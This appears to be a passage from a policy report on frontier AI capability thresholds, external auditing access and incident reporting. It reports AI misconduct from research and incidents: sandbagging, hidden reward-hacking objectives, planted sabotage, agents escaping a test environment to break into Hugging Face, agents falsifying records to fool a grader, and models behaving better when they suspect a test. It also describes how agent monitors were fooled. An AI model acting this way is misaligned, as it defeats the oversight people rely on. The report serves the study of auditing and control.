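OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar designs with different wording. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold at giving novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" threshold covers helping experts create new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets its main threshold at help to people with low to medium resources that would add expected harm on a severe scale. It also sets lower alert thresholds to leave time to prepare.

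A model could therefore reach one company's threshold and not another's, even if all three companies had identical test results for it. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is stricter than Anthropic's comparison with 2023 because it counts help that earlier chatbots could give. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, since it requires an estimate of harm.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also had test results that left it unclear whether a model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Weeks later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for the same kind of danger. OpenAI's commitments, like Anthropic's, also depend on what its rivals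 do, because its framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Do the published results support the conclusions?

Outsiders have checked a few of the companies' arguments. METR (2026), with access to some unpublished material, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR had significant concerns about the analysis and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk could still have been very low.

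The evidence on weapons often depends on a few people. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialists described in the company's new threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this conclusion relied mostly on experts' judgements of the model, that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Other companies had even less evidence from trials with people. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for such trials at seven companies and listed one only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 in 2024.

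Multiple-choice tests are cheaper, but in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned whether they show that an amateur could carry out the work. Hong and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the hands-on skill that these tests don't measure.

Better reporting would at least make such weaknesses visible. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that includes a three-page template. Companies that follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. A company could follow the standard perfectly and still use a poor test, but readers could see that the test was poor.

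### What a regulator could take from this

Some of the difficulties are measurement problems that money would reduce. A regulator could pay for larger laboratory trials and repeat them as models improve. It would have to work quickly, because Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then the companies had released stronger models.

No trial can determine whether the line should be at 2.8 times or 1.5 times, or who should bear the burden of proof in the grey zone. Both are value judgements, which a company currently makes on everyone's behalf. Precautions can also make a model much less useful. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those from students and medical researchers.

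Commercial pressure is the most likely explanation for the escape clauses and the end of the pause commitment, and Anthropic made much the same point in its argument about competitors. A law that applied to every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful. But companies would still have an incentive to underrate their models' capabilities, because they would lose money when a model crossed a threshold. A company therefore shouldn't be the only one to test its models. Smaller steps between safeguards would also help, since a company has less reason to dispute a result that requires a new classifier than one that delays a release by a year.

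A regulator could also require any company that rewords a threshold to report whether its current models would cross the old version. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to say in May 2026 whether its models could "significantly help" a team to build a new weapon, and readers could have used the answer to judge the new wording. California already makes developers publish a justification when they change their frameworks, but Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so that requirement may not cover changes to its voluntary policy.

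## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

An outsider who wants to check a company's claims about its models needs some access to the models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), companies usually decide how much access to give, and often allow only black-box access. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much more an auditor finds with deeper access.

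### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, a claim that later experiments tested. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will reveal a problem. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

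White-box access allows several techniques that black-box access rules out. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, use fine-tuning to bring back dangerous abilities that safety training only suppressed, and read the model's internal states. For example, if no classifier could work out a user's politics from the internal states, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to each user's politics than ordinary tests, which can only collect examples in which it doesn't.

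Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A developer could limit leaks by hosting auditors on site, or by letting them run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

The paper reviews techniques and does not compare auditors who had different access to the same model. It makes a good case that deeper access gives an auditor more options, but it doesn't show how many more problems the auditor would find. Some of its evidence also suggests a way around limited access, since researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that black-box access is the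 minimum for an informative audit, but left open when an auditor needs more.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could only send the model queries, while successful auditors had the weights and the training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

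This result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The game also can't separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the training data.

People who know the answer can't play again, so Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal states and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

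Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of an open model from Meta. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end.

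With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 52–58%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as ones that made the target write the user's next message instead of its own. White-box tools improved the agent's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. One, which adjusts a model's internal states to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

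This suggests that deeper access doesn't always produce a better audit. Internal access may still be useful, because the agent often had good evidence from a white-box tool but failed to draw the right conclusion, and a better investigator might have succeeded. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The successful black-box tools also needed more access than a chat window gives. They make the model write the user's message or continue a text without chat formatting, which requires control over the raw text the model receives. A law that guaranteed "black-box access" without specifying this control could leave auditors unable to use the best tools in the study.

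It is even less clear how much an auditor gains from being able to fine-tune a model. In a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside researchers, some models were hiding their abilities during tests (sandbagging). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the auditors misjudged most of the models, even after being allowed to train them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

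Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify it as grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box. If a statute used one of these labels without listing the permitted techniques, it would be open to dispute whether auditors could use fine-tuning, which is a useful technique.

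Black-box tests can be enough when a model doesn't try to hide. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher correctly identified all five within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated auditor had produced. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations, so the researcher's time mattered as well as access.

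### Varying access, data and computing power together

These games mostly compare tools or levels of access. An auditor also needs data and computing power, and more of either might make up for shallow access. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, designed an experiment to measure this:

1. They choose something for the auditor to find out and a score for how well the auditor does.
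2. They build a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job. Its input is whatever the auditor can obtain from the model, and its output is an estimate or a verdict.
3. They vary three resources. Access starts with the model's answers, then adds the numerical scores behind them, and then adds hidden layers (the internal stages of calculation), beginning with those closest to the output. Data is the number of queries. Computing power is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.
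4. They train and test the probe at every combination of the three, 64 times each with different random choices.
5. They draw lines through the combinations that give equal audit quality, like contour lines on a map.

If a line of equal audit performance connects "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", the auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit.

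**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. If a lender's classifier approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

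This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and looking inside the program is a poor substitute for running it on more applicants. In the lender example, a simple comparison has a standard error of about 0.10 with 50 applicants from each group and 0.01 with 5,000 from each.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the probe detected these swapped answers. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

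With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, it scored about 0.58 with access to the numerical score behind each prediction and about 0.69 with access to the three hidden layers. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model. The probe therefore needed access to more than the predictions, but even with full access the average audit made many mistakes.

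The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a cruder swap, the substitute answers had numerical scores close to zero, and those scores alone were enough for near-perfect detection. The researchers then made detection harder by choosing substitutes about which the model was similarly confident. A rule based on the cruder swap would have given auditors too little access to detect the more careful one.

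**Lies.** The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is a city, after an instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction, and had to tell whether the reply was a lie. These are the average AUROC scores:

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
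|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

Raising a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 can more than double the share of lies it catches. Suppose an auditor sets the cutoff so that only 1% of honest replies cause a false alarm. If the suspicion scores for honest replies and for lies follow normal distributions of equal spread, the probe would catch about 30% of lies with an AUROC of 0.90 and about 72% with 0.98.

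The results also varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the reply text. On Mistral's model, more data could fully make up for having no access to the hidden layers, which was not true on average. An access rule tested on one company's model could therefore be too strict or too lenient for another's.

### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on other kinds of lies. In one set, a model falsely told a user with harmful intentions that it didn't know an answer. In another, it gave such a user the wrong option on a multiple-choice question. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and for Mistral's model did no better than chance.

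More training data often made the probes' scores on new lies slightly worse, and deeper access did the same for some kinds of lie. The probes had probably learned details of their training examples that were irrelevant elsewhere. One such detail may be the instruction to deceive, which the probes never received directly. The model had read it before replying, so the hidden layers could contain traces of it. Some of the benefit of internal access may therefore have come from detecting that someone had told the model to lie.

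This is the most serious limitation for a regulator, who would care mainly about lies that nobody has instructed a model to tell. A score of 0.98 in the laboratory provides little evidence about those lies.

### Exchanging one resource for another

If extra transcripts can substitute for deeper access, an auditor and a developer can negotiate over both. A developer who refuses to reveal hidden layers could offer thousands of extra transcripts instead. Suppose a secure facility for inspecting hidden layers costs $20,000 and each transcript, with a reliable label of "lie" or "honest", costs $5. An auditor who needs an AUROC of 0.90 could pay $15,000 for 3,000 transcripts, or $20,500 for the facility and 100 transcripts. At $10 a transcript, the facility would be cheaper. If the audit needs an AUROC of 0.95, neither option is good enough, and the auditor needs both hidden-layer access and more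 than 100 transcripts.

For swapped answers, no number of queries could replace access, but for fairness gaps, an auditor would do better to give up internal access and ask for more queries. A rule could therefore name the task, the quality that the audit must reach, and the combinations of resources that have reached it in tests. This would be more useful than setting one level of access for every audit.

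*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) provides some theory for such exchanges. It proves that an auditor with black-box access needs on the order of 1/g² samples from the population, where a smaller g means a more demanding audit. If the auditor can choose the random numbers that a data generator uses, the requirement falls to the order of 1/g. For g = 0.01, ignoring constants, this reduces the number from 10,000 to 100. The proof covers particular statistical claims, not open-ended questions such as whether a model has a hidden objective.

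The contour lines are also approximate. Each point is the best of 64 runs, judged on the test data, and a real auditor would not know which run was best, so might get worse results than the lines show. A better-designed probe, though, might achieve more with the same resources. The lines are a useful guide to which resources matter for a task, but their exact positions shouldn't be written into a contract.

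### From the laboratory to a real audit

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and three small hidden layers, and their data was synthetic. A frontier model is far larger and does many more things. The lie-detection models are closer to real products, but anyone can download them, so the researchers could extract every internal value themselves.

In these experiments, the probes were also trained on labelled examples, either classifiers with known fairness gaps or replies already marked as lies or honest. An auditor of a new frontier model may have no labelled examples of the fault that matters most. Giving that auditor more data would mean finding or creating such examples, which is much harder than sending the model more queries.

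Planting faults on purpose solves the labelling problem, but the results of an audit can then depend on how the models were trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses to Asian patients. White-box tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but one of them made the age bias harder to find. The paper also re-examines an older set of models, which the original developers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no", so the models gave no reasons when asked. An auditor who relied on questions would do badly with such a model because of this training, which has little to do with black-box access in general.

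Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar effect. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with ones that arise naturally.

Most of these designs also assume a cooperative developer. In the swapped-answer task, the developer lied about the output, but the auditor still received genuine internal values for the substitute input. A developer who expected an inspection might invent those values or present a different model. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers would be harder than faking one output, but they did not test a developer who tried. An auditor would need a way to confirm that the internal values came from the model the public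 uses.

The contour lines leave out training data, documents and the auditor's time, although Casper and colleagues asked for the first two. Training data helped auditors win the 2025 game, so an access rule based only on hidden layers could deny auditors one of their most useful resources.

### An experiment designed to set a rule

A regulator could commission an experiment that avoids many of these problems. It would start from the claims that the law requires an auditor to check, such as that a model is not hiding dangerous abilities. One team would prepare production-scale models, some with faults and some without. It would plant faults using several different methods and include natural ones that developers have already found. The team should try to fool the auditors. The harmless models should have odd but innocent habits, as they did in the game that Taylor and colleagues describe,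 so that an auditor can't score well by calling every model dangerous.

The organisers would then assign auditors at random to different kinds of access. One group might only query the models, another might also fine-tune them, a third might also inspect their hidden layers, and a fourth might also see training data and documents. All would have the same time and budget, and none would know which models were faulty. Some faults should be of kinds the auditors had never practised on. The main results would be the share of faulty models each group caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged, since a regulator needs to weigh missed faults against false alarms.

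Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing games with human auditors, but it is affordable. Suppose auditors who can only query a model catch half of the faulty models, and auditors with access to hidden layers catch 70%. The organisers would need roughly 90 independent audits of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the first phase of their final game, Taylor and colleagues gave the auditors 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 hours per model. At that rate, the two groups would need about 5,800 hours, or three years of one person's work, plus time for the harmless models. The organisers could save money by having AI agents try many combinations first and using human auditors only for the most promising ones.

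Getting access to the models would be harder than paying the auditors. Anthropic's sabotage test shows that a company can run a blind auditing game on a version of a production model, but the auditor was an Anthropic employee. A regulator would need either the cooperation of several developers or the legal power to require it.

The experiment should also measure how much each level of access increases the risk of theft. A separate team could receive the same access as each group of auditors and try to copy the model or extract trade secrets. If fine-tuning helped auditors catch many more faulty models and the separate team learned little from it, the case for requiring that access would be strong. Legislators would have to decide whether the risk was justified if access to hidden layers helped auditors catch only a few more faulty models but made the model much easier to copy.

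## What access outside evaluators have been given in practice

Researchers who experiment with audits can often inspect a model's internals and retrain it. An evaluator of a commercial frontier model works under an agreement with the developer, and that agreement determines what the evaluator can use and read, how long the work can take, and what the public can see.

### Two scales for describing access

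The European Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to make the word more definite by separating access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock and colleagues then combine these into three access levels and match each level to a standard in the Code:

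| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questioning the model, including versions without safety training, and reading its raw chain of thought | System prompt, topics in the training data, how well safety filters work, company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and seeing token probabilities | Also tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
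| AL3 | Also seeing and changing internal states | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

(The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

The three parts affect one another. For example, a developer could hand over hundreds of pages of documents two days before a release, leaving the evaluator too little time to use them. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can replace another, though experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest whether it can depends on what the evaluator is looking for.

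They matched the levels to the Code using their own reading of it and public reports of what companies provide, so a regulator could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. The levels also don't fully match their labels. AL1 is described as "minimal information", but it includes performance figures for safety filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

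An audit can score well on one scale and badly on the other. For example, an evaluator who can inspect every internal value of a model has AL3 access, but if they have to take the company's word that this is the model its customers use, the audit provides little assurance about the product.

### Tests before a release

The best-documented cases are ones that a company agreed to. They can show that a kind of access is possible, and often what its limits kept evaluators from doing. They may not be typical, because an evaluator whom a company turns away has no results to publish. Measuring how many more faults a better-equipped evaluator would have found would take a controlled experiment.

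OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes this work as open-ended, with the teams using their own methods. Outside evaluators have often had little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These tests therefore fell well short of AL1's standard for testing time, although AL1 supposedly describes existing best practice.

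In a week, evaluators can run their existing tests but usually can't build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Sonnet 4.5 showed little deception in testing, but Apollo Research was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues say that full records of a developer's own tests could help an evaluator tell whether a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

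METR (2026) lists what it received for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could query the final model and a version without guard rails, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR's model access was close to AL1 and did not include the model's internal states.

This kind of testing is voluntary, so a company can stop offering it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute has more technical staff than most evaluators, but it still depends on companies for access to their models.

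### One assessment of four companies

METR had much more access for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their own staff used the models.

One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models do their hard thinking in writing, so METR concluded that these models would find it very difficult to fool the monitors. An outsider who could only send questions to a model could not have found this out.

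METR assessed the companies as a whole instead of testing one model just before its release. This suits the risk it was studying, because a company's staff may use a powerful model long before the public can, or use one that the company never releases. METR says its broad access let it reach a conclusion with fewer caveats than its earlier ones. It found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

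Some of the evidence still consisted of the companies' own statements. For example, METR considered the companies' assurances that they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look legible. An auditor seeking a higher level of assurance would want to check the training records.

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on how to structure the assessment and negotiate the agreements. If every evaluator has to negotiate its own access, they will put a lot of effort into terms that a standard contract or a regulation could settle once for all of them.

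### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

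OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers also could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The outside evaluators could not query the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it meant that nobody could put the model in a similar situation and see what it did, which is an obvious way to test any explanation of its behaviour.

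The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. The new transcripts led them to substantially revise their report. The review would have been considerably worse if it had ended after the two days originally planned.

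The researchers checked whether they had the relevant records by taking a random sample of 100 messages the agents had sent one another and looking for the transcript each came from. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this method when a company selects the data, if they have a second set of records to sample from.

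Even with the right data, the researchers had only six days to analyze roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 50 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

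METR had called for independent investigations of such incidents the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted investigators to work out what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access this would require, which the table compares with what the researchers got:

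| Access METR wanted for investigators | Access in the OpenAI review |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them nearly complete |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the agreed scope |

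The review could therefore establish much about what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not why training produced a model that behaves this way. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The missing explanation would matter less if a second, deeper investigation followed.

The review does not fit a single access level. The researchers read complete chains of thought, in greater quantity than most evaluators of a commercial model ever see, but they had no access to the main model and less than a third of the time AL1 specifies. Audit reports should therefore describe model access, information and time separately, even if a regulator wants one label.

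### An incident that the law may not have covered

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this one arguably did not qualify. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer, has three elements, and all of them are open to dispute here.

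- **The model must use "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete their task. METR's later review found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. As far as the reviewers could see, they wanted to fool an automatic marking program, and it is unclear whether such a program counts as "monitoring".
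- **It must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".** OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The answer depends on how broadly a court would read "this behavior".
- **It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. An ability to hack without human help makes greater harm possible, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities.

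Lawyers can't resolve these questions without engineers to explain what the agents did and what the test was for. Engineers can't tell how much extra risk is "material", for the same reason they can't choose a capability threshold. The definition is also circular, because officials often need detailed information to judge whether a model deceived its developer, and an incident report is meant to give them that information.

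Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. They also want an agency to be able to refine the definition of a reportable event and demand details, since current laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

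A drafter could make such a rule easier to apply by tying it to an event that engineers can observe. For example, a company might have to report whenever a model gains access to a computer system outside its test environment without permission. The company could usually check this from its logs, without deciding what the model intended. Lawyers would still have to define "permission", particularly for an agent that finds a working password on the public internet.

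A broader definition would produce many more reports. A rule covering every case in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions would have included the 44 such incidents that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, and those have no minimum standard, the company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

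### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, bases its argument for deep access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every black-box evaluation.

In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers removed the model's remarks about possibly being in a test from its chain of thought, and the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so they would have seen only the 13.2% rate in the first comparison.

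Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned it in only 0.8%. If the internal measurement is accurate, an evaluator who read only the model's chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness.

Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get access to at least a model's raw chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning, and the model's internal states. If a company can adjust those states to make a model less suspicious of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should have access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company shows that outside evaluators don't need it.

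Under this last rule, parity, legislators would not have to list techniques that may be obsolete in a year. But a company with poor internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access, so the rule would also need to set a minimum. The rule might also discourage a company from adopting a powerful technique that it would then have to share.

Apollo Research tests models for the leading companies, so it would benefit from deeper access. Its argument for that access is still persuasive for tests of deception, because the companies themselves found effects that an outsider with black-box access would have missed. The argument is weaker for audits in general, because internal access helped with some tasks in the auditing experiments and hardly at all with others.

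### Trade secrets, security and staff time

Developers have reasonable grounds to be cautious about giving access. Evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. An evaluator with a version of a model that never refuses could use it to commit a crime, and a leaked list of weaknesses in a safety filter would help anyone trying to bypass it.

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another company had exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI wants tighter monitoring of high-risk evaluations, agreed conditions for stopping them, and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The institute is among the more capable evaluators, so a smaller organisation could have similar trouble.

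Deeper access also takes up the company's staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, prepare data and answer questions, and the people who understand a model best are often busy preparing its release. A four-week evaluation may delay that release. If the company keeps improving the model during the evaluation, the evaluators may be testing a version that nobody will use.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as secure reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, records of what each visitor opened, and one employee who coordinates the evaluation. They conclude that AL2 is already feasible. White-box access is less proven, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

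Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the details a company wants to protect are sometimes the ones an evaluator needs. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face review, for example, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, on the grounds that it was intellectual property. A reader trying to understand why the model misbehaved would want that context.

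### Control over published findings

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The talks were still changing. The companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

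Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to its models must get its approval for their reports until they have more experience. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports, and said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large. In June, however, its communications and legal team had required approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

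Such a review may change a report only slightly. METR (2025) described one material change to its report on how OpenAI had tested an open model. METR had referred to an early draft of OpenAI's paper when discussing whether OpenAI had followed a recommendation to give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the reference. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded to criticism of its thresholds.

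Evaluators may also soften a report without any request from the company. METR acknowledges that during the Hugging Face review it was aware that harsh treatment might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Even without a contractual right to edit a report, a company has influence over it because it can refuse the next investigation.

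Writing two versions of a report can protect both secrets and findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the public could get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full text. A regulator with both versions could judge whether a cut protected a trade secret or only avoided embarrassment.

### Evaluators inside the company

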